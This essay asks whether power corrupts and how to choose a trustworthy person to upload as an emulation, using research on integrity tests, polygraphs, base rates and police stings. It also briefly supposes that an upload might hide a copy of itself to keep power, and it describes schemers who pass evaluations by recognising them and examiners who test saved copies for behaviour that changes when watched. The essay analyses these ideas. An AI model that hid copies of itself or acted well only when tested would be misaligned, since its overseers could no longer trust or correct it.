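*Does power corrupt or enable? (2012)*, by DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, is the most encouraging study for anyone hoping to choose people who will not abuse power. The researchers measured moral identity, which is how important being fair and caring is to a person's sense of self. In a survey of working adults and an experiment with students, people with a weak moral identity were more selfish when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one were less selfish.

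In the experiment, students wrote either about a time when they had power or about an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool, which would run out if everyone took too much. After writing about an ordinary day, students took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. After writing about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5.

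This seems to conflict with the finding that honesty gave no protection. Moral identity may matter more than honesty, or it may matter only when people are remembering power and have little to gain. Bendahan and colleagues used real power and more money, so their result is probably the better guide to how people behave when they can gain from abusing power.

### What has failed to replicate

Psychologists often study power by asking people to remember a time when they had it, rather than by giving them any. They hope this will make people feel and act powerful for a few minutes. Several findings based on this method have not held up well.

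In the best-known example, which Adam Galinsky and colleagues published in 2006, people drew a capital E on their own foreheads. Those who had first recalled having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to everyone else, as if power had made them forget other people's point of view. A 2016 replication from the Many Labs 3 project, listed in FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, found no evidence of the effect. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) also reported an overall result consistent with no effect, and only one of its samples leaned in the predicted direction.

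*Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* suggests a simple reason for such failures. In two of its three studies, the usual exercises didn't clearly make people feel more powerful. Lammers et al. defend the method by arguing that it works when people can easily recall a time when they had power. Someone who struggles to recall one may end up feeling less powerful than before. This is plausible, but it also means researchers can't assume the exercise has worked.

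Even experiments that replicate often can't separate the effects of power from the effects of powerlessness. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies and found that 64 per cent compared people with high power to people with low power, with no group in between. If the powerful group behaves worse in such a study, power may have made them selfish, or powerlessness may have made the others unusually careful. Powerlessness can also make people behave worse. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* links it to more lying by people who want to look good.

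*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, and found that temporarily feeling powerful had no significant overall effect on helping, giving or cooperating. But when other people could see the behaviour, people who felt powerful were kinder than those who felt powerless, by 0.75 of a standard deviation. When nobody could see it, they were less kind by 0.37 of a standard deviation, although that estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no difference.

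If this pattern is real, it is a serious problem for anyone assessing a candidate, because power would improve people's conduct when examiners can see it and might worsen it when they can't. But the evidence is thin. Only 23 of the 106 results came from behaviour that was clearly public or clearly private, and several rows in the published tables give a positive effect with a negative range of uncertainty, or the reverse.

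Other recent work also casts doubt on a general rule that power corrupts. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status (2025)* reports that power made people more helpful than status did, even when helping could not improve their standing. *Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful* describes an experiment that varied power and respect separately among 142 people. A lack of respect made people with power less helpful, but did not have this effect on people without power. An upload that controlled a government while most citizens thought of it as software might also have power without respect.

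Wealth provides weaker evidence, since rich people do not necessarily have power over anyone. A review of more than 1,100 results found that people of higher social class are slightly more generous and cooperative (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta-analysis*), although some earlier experiments had suggested that people of higher status behave less ethically.

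The experiments best support the claim that power gives people more freedom to act on motives they already have. They also show that many ordinary people are selfish enough to break their own rules for a modest sum. The evidence that power changes people's values is weaker, but nobody has tested this with anything like the power an upload might have.

### From a classroom to a country

The leaders in these experiments divided small sums for less than a day, so we can't simply extrapolate from them to dictators. The most successful leader in Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment earned about $98. A dictator can take billions and have people killed. The temptation is far greater, but so is the harm, which might deter someone who would happily take a few francs from a classmate.

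Ruling for a long time also affects people in ways that a short game cannot. In *A bias towards power*, the physicist Nielsen argues that people defer to the powerful far more than they should, which leaves the powerful with little reason to improve their ideas and few people to tell them when they are wrong. A ruler who hears for 20 years that every decision was brilliant could do terrible things without becoming any less kind, because he would no longer know what his decisions did to people.

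Real rulers also have enemies who can threaten their power. The followers in the game couldn't vote the leader out, organise a strike or plan a murder, so the leader never had to choose between losing power and hurting someone to keep it. The experiments don't test how people respond to such threats, which prompt many of the worst things rulers do.

### How much depends on the ruler

Historical evidence has the opposite problem, since the stakes are real but nobody assigned the power at random. *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, partly gets around this by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. The timing of such deaths usually has little to do with the economy, so a sudden change in growth afterwards probably reflects the change of leader.

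Jones and Olken found that growth did change after such deaths, mainly in autocracies, with little effect in democracies. They estimated that a typical difference in quality between leaders changed growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over 20 years, that would make one country about 35 per cent richer than another that started level with it. The identity of an unchecked ruler therefore matters a great deal. For a plan to upload good people, this increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm from the choice of person.

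In *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (2020), Stephanie Rizio and Ahmed Skali studied autocrats and economic growth in 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. Some autocrats will preside over good years by chance, so the researchers compared the number of successful autocrats with the number that chance would produce. Autocrats with unusually good growth were no more common than expected by chance, but those with unusually bad growth were more common. Even the successful ones had mostly taken over economies that were already doing well.

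Economic growth is only a rough guide to whether a ruler is good, because a dictator who tortures his critics can still build excellent railways, and a decent one can have bad harvests through no fault of his own. But these results count against the common idea that benevolent autocrats are easy to find and that their countries prosper because of them.

They are weaker evidence of what an uploaded saint would do, because hardly any of these autocrats gained power by being kind. Many had to outmanoeuvre or kill their rivals, then hold off new ones. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and insiders removed 205 of them in coups. A leader who hesitates to imprison an ambitious general may not last long. A person chosen for an upload would not have had to win power this way, which is probably the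 best reason to expect her to do better than the average dictator.

Hereditary monarchs are a useful check on that hope, because they were born to power and didn't have to seek it. Acton's letter lists many wicked people in authority, including Henry VIII, Philip II of Spain and Louis XIV. These three inherited their thrones, so we can't explain their wickedness by saying that bad people seek power. But a prince grows up among servants and flatterers and expects to rule, so his example doesn't show what would happen to a kind schoolteacher who suddenly took charge.

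### People who gave power up

George Washington is the usual example of someone who could resist the temptation of power. He resigned as commander of the American army in 1783, when he might have used it to take control, and left the presidency in 1797 after two terms. A participant in the 2008 discussion doubted that this was a great sacrifice, since Washington was ageing and childless, and a crown would have brought him a lot of trouble and little that he lacked.

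Washington's slaveholding raises a more serious doubt. When he died in 1799, 317 enslaved people lived at his estate, and he owned 123 of them. His will provided for those 123 to go free, but for most of his life he had held nearly absolute power over people and used it for his own benefit. He refused to be king over his fellow citizens, but he did not see, or did not act on, the same objection to slavery. For an upload, this matters more than whether Washington found the crown tempting, because an upload might show great restraint toward people it regards as equals and treat everyone else quite differently.

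Giving up power also doesn't prove that someone used it well. The Roman general Sulla made himself dictator, published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, and then resigned and retired to the country.

Giving up power once does not show that someone will give it up again. Jerry Rawlings took power in Ghana in a coup in June 1979, had several former leaders shot, and handed over to an elected government that September. He overthrew that government on the last day of 1981 and stayed in office until 2001, when he left peacefully at the end of his second elected term.

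These cases weaken the suggestion, made in the 2011 exchange, that only people who had been tempted to abuse power and had resisted should be candidates. Yudkowsky had already given a related warning against concluding from a handful of stories about people refusing power that they would make good tyrants, though he thought we should praise them for each refusal. He argued that someone who has beaten the temptation should look for ways to avoid seizing power at all, which suggests that the best candidates would probably turn the job down.

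### Why leaving can be dangerous

Even a ruler who would like to give up power may fear being punished afterward. Nicolae Ceaușescu fled from the crowds in Bucharest on 22 December 1989, and soldiers shot him three days later. Augusto Pinochet gave up the presidency of Chile in 1990 after losing a referendum and stayed on as head of the army, but British police arrested him in London in 1998. Charles Taylor resigned as president of Liberia in 2003 in return for asylum in Nigeria. Nigeria handed him over in 2006, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

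Other rulers can learn from what happened to these three, though many people will feel that the three deserved worse. A dictator who expects prison has a strong reason to stay in office, whatever he thinks of power itself. Each crime he commits to keep his position gives more people a reason to punish him if he loses it, so leaving may get harder each time. From outside, this could look exactly like a good man slowly going bad, even if his feelings about other people had hardly changed.

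An upload would be in an even weaker position after stepping down, because it would be at the mercy of whoever controlled its computer and could not escape abroad. It might want to keep power, or hide a copy of itself, out of fear alone. If it had made enemies by governing well, being innocent might not make it feel any safer.

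## Can existing tests pick out someone who will not abuse power?

If power mostly lets people act on motives they already have, a good enough test could find the bad motives before the scan. Employers, courts and spy agencies have worked on such tests for about a century. Nobody has checked whether any of them predicts the abuse of absolute power, because so few people have held it. The evidence comes from shop assistants who steal, prisoners who reoffend and officials who cheat their employers.

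A test's validity is the correlation between people's scores and their later conduct. A validity of 0.3 is respectable for a test of character. At that level, about 60 per cent of the people in the better-scoring half will also be in the better-behaved half, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

### Asking candidates how honest they are

Many employers give applicants an integrity test, a questionnaire meant to predict theft, absenteeism and other misconduct. Some tests have direct questions about whether the applicant has ever stolen from an employer, or how a company should treat a thief. Others look like ordinary personality questionnaires and have questions about recklessness or trouble with authority.

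In *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993), Deniz Ones and colleagues combined 665 validity figures and found that integrity tests predicted supervisors' ratings of job performance with an average validity of 0.41. The tests also predicted misconduct, but they predicted disruptive behaviour in general better than theft. This suggests they may be poor at predicting one very specific act, such as seizing a government.

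Critics worried that much of the evidence came from companies that sell the tests. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, applied stricter rules about which studies to include and found a validity of only 0.15 for job performance. Studies by those companies averaged 0.27, and other studies averaged 0.12. For misconduct, the validity was 0.32 overall, but it was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, 0.15 when researchers used employers' records and 0.11 when other people reported it.

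Someone who admits to bad behaviour on a test will probably admit to it in a survey as well, so the 0.42 partly measures frankness and is likely too high. Employers' records miss every theft that nobody notices, which probably makes the 0.15 too low. The true figure is likely to be between the two.

The two groups never settled their dispute. Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012), in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, objected that the newer review used only part of the evidence and included scales that were not integrity tests. Van Iddekinge's group replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30 per cent of the older studies they could obtain met their standards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*,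 also found no good explanation for the gap between the two results. They averaged slightly revised versions of the results and got 0.31, but this figure measures how well the tests predict job performance, and a very capable tyrant might do most of a job well.

Psychologists have also looked for the underlying trait. Honesty-humility, one of six broad traits in a widely used model of personality, covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. One questionnaire item is whether people would be tempted to use counterfeit money if they were sure of getting away with it. Daniel Heck and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 16 studies in which 5,002 people had a chance to cheat for money. People with higher honesty-humility scores were clearly less likely to cheat, and no other trait usefully improved the prediction.

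Guilt-proneness is a narrower trait. Taya Cohen and colleagues (2011) measured it by asking people to imagine private misdeeds, such as keeping extra change a cashier gave them by mistake, and to say how bad they would feel. In later experiments, guilt-prone people were more likely to return money a stranger had entrusted to them. This trait is close to what uploaders need, because guilt can restrain someone even when nobody will find out. But people feel guilty only about things they think are wrong, so a ruler who believes harsh rule saves his subjects' souls may feel guilty about being too gentle.

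All these questionnaires are easy to fake, since anyone can see which answer sounds better. Having friends and former colleagues answer instead makes faking harder, but they can report only what they have seen. Even an accurate score may not be enough, because in Bendahan and colleagues' experiment, extra power increased selfishness in honest leaders about as much as in everyone else.

### Psychopathy and background checks

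A psychopath has little empathy or remorse and often manipulates other people. The standard measure of psychopathy is Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist. A trained examiner interviews the person, reviews their records, and scores 20 characteristics from 0 to 2. High scores predict reoffending moderately well among prisoners. The records make the checklist harder to fake than a questionnaire, but they help much less with a candidate who has never been in trouble.

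The examiners may also be biased. Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid more than 100 forensic experts to score the same offenders and let them believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher psychopathy scores. Examiners who badly wanted a particular person uploaded might similarly score that person too low.

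Some psychopathic traits look like good leadership. Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues (2012) used experts' ratings of 42 American presidents and found that historians tended to think better of the bolder and more fearless ones. An interview panel might prefer such a candidate too.

Excluding psychopaths would still be sensible, but they make up only about 1 per cent of the population, so this would remove very few of the business students who took money from their followers.

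Background checks rely on what a candidate has already done. Investigators look for crimes, debts, drug use and suspicious contacts, and talk to people who know the candidate. Reference checks have an estimated validity of 0.26 for predicting job performance, but the estimate is old, and Sackett and colleagues did not have enough information to update it. A dishonest candidate can choose friendly referees or behave well for a few years.

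A check can also correctly clear someone who later becomes untrustworthy. Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, when he was short of money. An investigator in 1962 could not have discovered his plan because he did not have one yet.

### Ten spies among 10,000

The polygraph, or lie detector, records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions. It doesn't detect lies directly. An honest person who is afraid of failing may show the same responses as a liar, and a liar can disguise them with physical or mental tricks. Ames passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, while he was spying.

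The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example of why even a fairly accurate test can fail. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and its test has an accuracy index of 0.90. This means if we pick one spy and one loyal employee at random, the spy will look more deceptive 90 per cent of the time. If the agency sets the test to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,598 loyal employees will fail too. Only 8 of the 1,606 people who fail, or 0.5 per cent, are spies.

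The agency could make the test harder to fail, so that only 39 loyal employees failed it. More than 99.5 per cent of the results would then be correct, but the test would catch only 2 spies and clear the other 8.

Real polygraphs are probably worse than this. The median index was 0.86 in the laboratory studies that the National Research Council examined, but nearly all of those studies asked about one specific event, such as a staged theft. Screening questions are vaguer, and screening job applicants also requires guessing about the future. The National Research Council asks, for instance, whether past drug use predicts spying. The polygraph may still be useful for frightening people into confessing, as long as they believe it works.

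An agency can't dismiss 1,600 loyal people to get rid of 8 spies, but someone choosing people to upload could reject thousands of innocent candidates because they need only a few. The risk for them is the dangerous people who pass, whose number depends on the base rate, the share of all candidates who would abuse power. The table shows the results of the same test, which catches 80 per cent of dangerous people and wrongly fails 16 per cent of safe ones, for four imaginary groups.

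| Candidates who would abuse power | Those who pass who would abuse power |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 90% | 68% |

Nobody knows what share of people would abuse absolute power, so we can't tell which row applies. If the share is small, passing the test makes a low risk even lower. If Acton was right that great men are almost always bad, more than two thirds of the people who pass will be dangerous.

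### The best of 1,000

Organisers might hope to make up for a weak test by giving it to many people and choosing the top scorer. If they test 1,000 candidates, and both the test scores and the candidates' real restraint with power follow a bell curve, the top score will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, which looks extraordinary.

Most of that is luck. The winner's expected restraint is the score multiplied by the validity. With a validity of 0.3, that is 0.3 × 3.2, or about 1 standard deviation above average. The winner is probably more restrained than about five people in six, but the most restrained person in the group is probably someone else with a mediocre score. On average, about 240 of the other candidates would have been a better choice.

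The next table shows how the result changes with the test's validity. Integrity tests predicted misconduct with a validity of 0.15 when researchers measured it from employers' records and 0.42 when they measured it from confessions. Even for predicting ordinary job performance, none of the selection methods that Sackett and colleagues re-estimated has an average validity above 0.42.

| Validity | Winner's expected restraint (standard deviations above average) | Chance that the winner is below average |
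|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 16% |
| 0.42 | 1.4 | 7% |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 1% |

A person may need to be far more restrained than average to hold absolute power safely. Suppose only the most restrained 5 per cent of people could do so. With a validity of 0.3, the winner would have about a 24 per cent chance of being one of them. That is almost five times the chance for someone picked at random, but the choice would still be unsafe about three times in four.

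Testing more people helps little. The best score among a million candidates would be about 4.9 standard deviations above average, but the winner's expected restraint would rise only from about 1.0 to 1.5 standard deviations above average. Adding a different kind of test is an easier way to improve selection. Two tests that each have a validity of 0.3 have a combined validity of 0.42 if their scores are unrelated, but only 0.35 if the scores correlate at 0.5, as scores on two honesty questionnaires easily might. The National Research Council thought that combining methods should help to catch spies, but found no serious research on it.

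These calculations also assume that a test is as valid at the very top of the scale as it is elsewhere. It may not be, because the people with the highest scores may include the best liars.

### Who puts themselves forward

The outcome depends on who applies as well as on how good the test is. If dishonest people are keener to apply, the candidates will be less honest on average than the general public.

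In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2014) asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India, to roll a die 42 times in private and write down the results. A one earned half a rupee and a six earned three, so students could earn more by lying, and nobody could prove that any particular student had lied. Honest reports should add up to about 147 points and reach 173 only about once in a hundred times, but about 34 per cent of the students reported totals of 173 or more.

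Students who appeared to cheat were 6.3 per cent more likely to want a government job. Students who kept more money for themselves instead of sharing it with a charity were also more likely to want one.

To test whether cheating at dice was related to conduct at work, Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses, with sweets as the prize. Inspectors had been making surprise visits to the nurses' health centres for two years. Nurses with above-median dice totals were 7.1 per cent more likely to be fraudulently absent. This difference is small, but the nurses' questionnaire answers about bribery and promotion did not predict their absences at all. Hanna and Wang suspect that people can game such explicit questions.

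*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2018) found the opposite pattern in Denmark. In the study, 862 students of law, economics and political science in Copenhagen guessed 40 rolls of a die and reported each guess only after seeing the roll. An honest student should guess right about 6.7 times. A student who claimed 20 correct guesses had probably lied in about 40 per cent of the rounds, since 16 lies plus 4 lucky guesses in the other 24 rounds makes 20.

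By this measure, students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36 per cent of the time, and the others 46 per cent. The honest students were also more generous to charity and cared less about pay. Danish public jobs pay less than private ones, which seems to put off the dishonest students. When the researchers asked the students to imagine higher public salaries, more of the dishonest ones chose the public sector.

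Who applies therefore seems to depend on what the job offers. An upload could live for centuries, think hundreds of times faster than anyone else and perhaps govern a country. It would be hard to make such a job as unattractive to greedy people as one with a modest Danish salary. The organisers could add drawbacks, such as strict supervision and a short term, or approach people who had not applied.

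Either would probably help only a little. The Danish gap of 10 percentage points is about a quarter of the standard deviation in cheating among the students. The would-be civil servants and the would-be bankers both included plenty of cheats and plenty of honest people.

### Choosing partly by lot

Competition may also make leaders worse by persuading winners that they deserve whatever they can take. Some old institutions tried to prevent this by drawing lots. Venice alternated lotteries and votes to choose its doge. From 1718 the University of Basel picked its professors by lot from a shortlist of up to three qualified candidates, because powerful families had been arranging the appointments.

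*How to prevent leadership hubris?* (Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, 2020) tested the Basel method with 864 students in Zurich. The researchers divided the students into groups of six and gave everyone a general knowledge quiz. In some groups the best scorer became the leader. In others the researchers chose the leader by lot, either from all six members or from the three best scorers. The leader then divided money between herself and her five followers, in a version of the game that Bendahan and colleagues had used. In the greediest option, the leader kept 370 points and gave each follower 10.

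*Randomly selecting leaders could prove to be a remedy for hubris* (2020) reports that the method of selection made almost no difference on average to how much leaders misused their power. But overconfident leaders, who thought they had answered more questions correctly than they had, misused it less when they were chosen by lottery from a shortlist than when they won the competition outright. Each method produced only 48 leaders, and they ruled for a few minutes, so this is weak evidence that a lottery would keep a ruler humble for 20 years. The lottery also selected less able leaders. They had solved about 3.5 more quiz questions than their followers, compared with almost 7 more for leaders who won the competition.

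For choosing an upload, I think the better argument for a lottery has nothing to do with humility.

A lottery among the top scorers makes faking less likely to succeed. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 candidates can fake well enough to raise their scores by two standard deviations. One of those 20 will then get the top score about 84 per cent of the time. If the organisers instead draw lots among the 50 best scorers, a faker will win only about 24 per cent of the time. When nobody is faking, however, the lottery lowers the winner's expected restraint from about 1.0 to 0.6 standard deviations above average. The lottery is still worth using if the organisers suspect even a little faking.

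The best predictor of greed in the Zurich experiment was whether a student, before the quiz, had returned any of the money a partner had trusted them with. Students who kept it all were much more likely to divide money selfishly when they became leaders, with a correlation of 0.41. That is stronger than the correlation for most questionnaires, but both decisions involved small sums and took place within the same hour.

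### People who gave a kidney to a stranger

Good deeds are harder to fake when they require a large sacrifice. Every year a few hundred Americans give a kidney to someone they have never met. They undergo major surgery, spend weeks recovering and accept a risk of death of roughly one to three in 10,000.

Abigail Marsh and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of 19 such donors and 20 other people. The donors' brains responded more strongly to pictures of frightened faces, and their right amygdala, a region involved in recognising fear, was larger on average. Researchers have found the opposite pattern in people with psychopathic traits. Kruti Vekaria and colleagues (2017) asked people to choose between keeping money and sharing it with someone else. Most people share much less with a stranger than with a close friend, but this drop was far smaller among the donors.

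Shawn Rhoads and colleagues (2023) compared unusually altruistic people, including kidney donors, heroic rescuers and aid workers, with ordinary volunteers. High honesty-humility was among the things that best distinguished the altruists. This is encouraging because the trait includes modesty and fairness as well as kindness. But the researchers tested people after their good deeds, and donating a kidney may lead someone to think of herself as more honest.

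Generosity also goes with honesty in ordinary people. In both India and Denmark, students who gave more to charity cheated less in a dice game. So kidney donors are probably less likely than most people to govern out of greed or to enjoy cruelty.

It is much less clear that kidney donors would leave people alone. A donor gives a kidney to a patient who wants it and can always refuse, so donating doesn't test how she treats people who reject her help. Some donors go ahead even though their families beg them not to, because they are convinced it is right. This takes courage, but a ruler who was just as convinced she was right might force her plans on a whole country. No study has followed kidney donors into positions of great power.

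The timing of a kidney donation matters too. Someone who donated in 2010 can't have been hoping to be chosen for an upload. But if the organisers announced that they preferred kidney donors, a would-be dictator might donate a kidney for the chance to rule a country.

### What a clean record is worth

One participant in the 2011 exchange wanted to choose among people who had resisted the temptation to abuse power. A long record of honesty seems like the best evidence, since it shows what someone did rather than what she says she would do.

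But a dangerous person can have the same record. Suppose that 50 of 100 candidates would abuse absolute power. Half of those 50 also cheat on their expenses and bully their assistants. The other 25 behave perfectly when they have little to gain, perhaps because they are patient or because small gains do not tempt them. A flawless background check would remove the first 25. It would leave 50 safe candidates and 25 dangerous ones, so a third of those with clean records would still abuse power. Another 20 years of good behaviour would not improve these odds, because the remaining dangerous candidates would behave well too.

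None of those 25 is necessarily a hypocrite. A bookkeeper who has never taken $100 from the till has shown that her honesty is worth more to her than $100. Even she may not know what she would do for a billion dollars, or to save her child. In Bendahan and colleagues' experiment, leaders who had resisted smaller gains sometimes gave in when the researchers added a larger one.

Temptations also differ in kind. Refusing a bribe shows that someone can resist money, but the worst rulers have often wanted something else, such as revenge, glory or a perfect society. Most honest bookkeepers have never had a chance to silence a critic or make everyone else live by their principles, so their honesty with money doesn't show whether they would.

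A record is also incomplete. It contains only what somebody noticed and dared to report, and powerful people are good at discouraging reports.

The most useful records probably come from people who were once under the candidate's power. Examiners could talk to the patients of a nurse who worked alone at night, the prisoners of a former governor, or the junior staff of a professor who could have ended their careers. These people see conduct that the candidate's friends and superiors don't. But the nurse knew that a patient might complain and that she could lose her job, while an upload with absolute power would have neither worry.

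## Can a candidate cleverer than the examiners be tested, and does copying help?

Suppose a woman wants absolute power and is clever enough to notice whenever someone is testing her. She returns the wallet an examiner dropped, stays calm when an actor insults her, and gives back control of an imaginary country on the day she promised to. She may keep this up for 20 years, because she wants the power enough to wait for it. A woman who would never abuse power does the same things for better reasons, and the examiners can't tell the two apart. Better questions can improve an ordinary screening test, but faking gets harder to detect as the candidates get cleverer, and uploaders want very clever ones.

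Examiners learn something from a test only if honest candidates and patient schemers pass it at different rates. This follows from Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose half the candidates are honest, half are schemers, and 99 per cent of each group pass. A candidate who passes still has a 50 per cent chance of being a schemer. If she passes a hundred such tests in a row, as 37 per cent of each group would, the chance is still 50 per cent.

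Suppose that a test catches 10 per cent of schemers and wrongly fails 1 per cent of honest candidates. If each schemer has an independent 10 per cent chance of slipping up on every test, someone who passes 20 tests has only a 13 per cent chance of being a schemer. But if the same careless 10 per cent of schemers fail every time, and the other 90 per cent recognise every test, someone who passes all 20 has a 52 per cent chance of being a schemer. That is slightly worse than the 50 per cent chance before the tests, because the 20 tests wrongly fail about 18 per cent of honest candidates but catch only 10 per cent of schemers.

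### The ring and the furnace

*The Ring of Gyges*, a passage from Plato's *The Republic*, describes a ring that makes its wearer invisible. A shepherd who has the ring gets himself sent to the king's court, seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon, who tells the story, argues that even a just man given a second ring would take other people's property, because nobody has "such an iron nature" that he would resist. If Glaucon is right, people behave justly because others can see them, so a good reputation shows only that someone has been careful about what others see.

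Glaucon also compares a perfectly unjust man, whom everyone admires because he never gets caught, with a perfectly just man who has a terrible reputation until he dies, so nobody can suspect him of being just for the rewards. This suggests looking for candidates who did the right thing when it made people hate them, such as a whistleblower whose colleagues never forgave her. But many people are unpopular for good reason, and if the organisers announced what they were looking for, a schemer could do something right but unpopular in order to be chosen.

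Later in the dialogue, Plato describes how a city should choose its guardians, the people who will protect and rule it. Examiners watch the candidates from childhood and set them tasks in which they might forget their duty to the city or be tricked out of it. The examiners then put the candidates through hard work and pain. Finally, they frighten the candidates and tempt them with pleasures, as trainers lead young horses into noise to see whether they will bolt. Plato compares this to testing gold in a furnace.

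Unlike gold in a furnace, a candidate may know they are being tested and put on an act. Starting in childhood helps, because a six-year-old has no plan to rule the city and could hardly keep up an act for 30 years. People choosing which adults to upload would have missed that chance. The guardians' trials test fear, pleasure and gullibility, whereas the ring gives someone power without consequences. The ideal test would combine the two by lending each candidate a ring that seemed to make them invisible but did not hide them from the examiners.

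### Secret tests of police officers

Police forces do something similar when they stage a situation and secretly watch what an officer does. They call this integrity testing, a name employers also use for honesty questionnaires. Parliament of Australia's *Integrity testing* lists some typical set-ups: an undercover officer hands in a wallet full of cash, or leaves valuables at the scene of a fake burglary. Testers may also put false information in a database to see whether a suspected officer leaks it. In one New York test, an undercover officer pretended to be drunk in an illegally parked car, and the policeman who dealt with him took $20.

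Testers pick some officers at random and target others because of complaints or other grounds for suspicion. The table's 2002 figures come from Baker and McGinty's (2010) report on the New York police department's internal records. The rest come from U4's *The efficacy of undercover integrity testing in preventing corruption*. A procedural failure means breaking the department's rules without committing a crime.

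| Programme | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 1996 review | 355 random | No criminal failures, 7 procedural |
| New York, 1996 review | 45 targeted | 12 criminal failures, 1 procedural |
| New York, 2002 | 486 of both kinds | 15 criminal failures, 39 procedural or supervisory |
| New South Wales, 1996–1999 | 90 targeted | 37% failed, 27% passed, 36% unresolved |
| Romania, 2007–2010 | 118 of both kinds, on 136 employees | 28% of employees failed |
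| Hungary, ten years | 8,830 | 137 led to criminal or administrative proceedings |

The forces used different tests and defined failure differently, so their rates are not directly comparable. Targeted tests should also catch more people than random ones, because their subjects are already under suspicion. But uploaders would presumably reject anyone under suspicion before the final round, so their tests would be more like the random ones.

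The 355 random tests found no crimes, but many of them can hardly have tempted anyone. DCAF's *Police Integrity Testing* (2020) reports that in 15 of 40 random tests reviewed in New York in 1996, the officers did not seem to notice the bait, and some never left their patrol car. Officers were alone, with no partner to witness a theft, in only 18 per cent of random tests, compared with 67 per cent of targeted ones. If those shares held for all 355 tests, and lone officers noticed the bait as often as pairs did, only about 40 tests involved a lone officer who noticed it.

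The officers may also have known they were being tested. The Commission to Combat Police Corruption's *Fifth Annual Report of the Commission* (2001) reviewed New York tests from 1998 and 1999 and found that the random scenarios had become so routine that officers might recognise them. The department replied that even an easily recognised test discourages misconduct. Its head of internal affairs told Baker and McGinty that he kept the number of tests secret so that any encounter might seem to be a test.

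Undercover testing can be an effective deterrent. In Moldova, officials reported 18 bribe offers and similar approaches in the seven and a half months of 2014 before a testing law took effect, and 158 in the remaining four and a half, according to U4. But some Hungarian traffic police responded by demanding bribes from more foreign drivers, who seemed less likely to be undercover officials. An upload with absolute power could abuse anyone without fear of punishment, so examiners would need to know how it behaved when it felt sure nobody was testing it.

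DCAF notes that many police forces require officers to pass an integrity test before promotion, and Moldova requires one for its chief of police. Testing before promotion is the closest parallel to what uploaders would be doing, but an ambitious officer would know when to expect the test.

Calm under provocation may be harder to fake than honesty about money, because anger takes over so quickly. City Journal describes New York tests in which undercover officers playing suspects shouted abuse at police to provoke them into violence. Only four officers failed in about 90 staged incidents, even though the testers usually chose officers with a reputation for a short temper. These tests are closer to what uploaders care about than tests of honesty about money, since a policeman who beats a suspect is abusing power over someone. But a two-second insult would give an upload running at 1,000 times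 human speed more than half an hour of its own time to compose itself. Examiners could prevent this by slowing the upload to human speed, but an upload that became a ruler might later insist on running faster.

Police testers must also avoid entrapment, which means pushing someone into a crime they would not otherwise have committed. The rule exists because an officer who fails the test may lose his job or go to prison. People choosing an upload would not have to punish candidates who fail, so they could push them much harder. They probably should, because a ruler will spend years surrounded by people urging terrible acts.

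### Testing the same person thousands of times

An officer who spots one test will be on guard for the next, but examiners could test an upload repeatedly without it remembering the earlier tests. They could save its state, put a copy in charge of an imaginary country, watch what it did, and then start again from the saved state, this time adding a war, a rebellion or a blackmailer. At 1,000 times human speed, 20 years in office would take about a week.

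Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that testing and copying could produce emulations with trusted motives. Examiners could give an emulation exhaustive psychological tests, put it in staged situations and observe its software directly. Once satisfied, they could run any number of copies from the same saved state, all starting with the same loyalties, and replace each copy after a short period of work, before its values had time to change.

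Copying would also allow experiments that nobody can do on an ordinary person. Suppose a copy is about to decide whether to imprison a critic. Examiners could save it at that moment and run the scene twice, once with a journalist in the room and once without. If the critic went to prison only when the journalist was absent, they would know that the copy's restraint depended on a witness. Without copying, they would have to compare different people, or the same person at different times.

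It is less clear what examiners would learn by observing the software directly. They could record every simulated neuron, but nobody knows how to infer a person's motives from the firing of neurons. They might tell some copies to lie and others to tell the truth, and compare their brain activity. The polygraph studies suggest this could mislead them, because a lie told on instruction may not resemble one told to gain power. The test would also miss a copy like Yudkowsky's sincere revolutionary, who would not be lying.

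Examiners would also be less able to rely on a candidate's facial expressions. Hanson expected that uploads might need new ways to trust one another, because they may have more conscious control over their expressions than we do. He thought that some families of copies would be very loyal to one another, while others would fight constantly. A candidate who had always been loyal to her friends might therefore work badly with her own copies.

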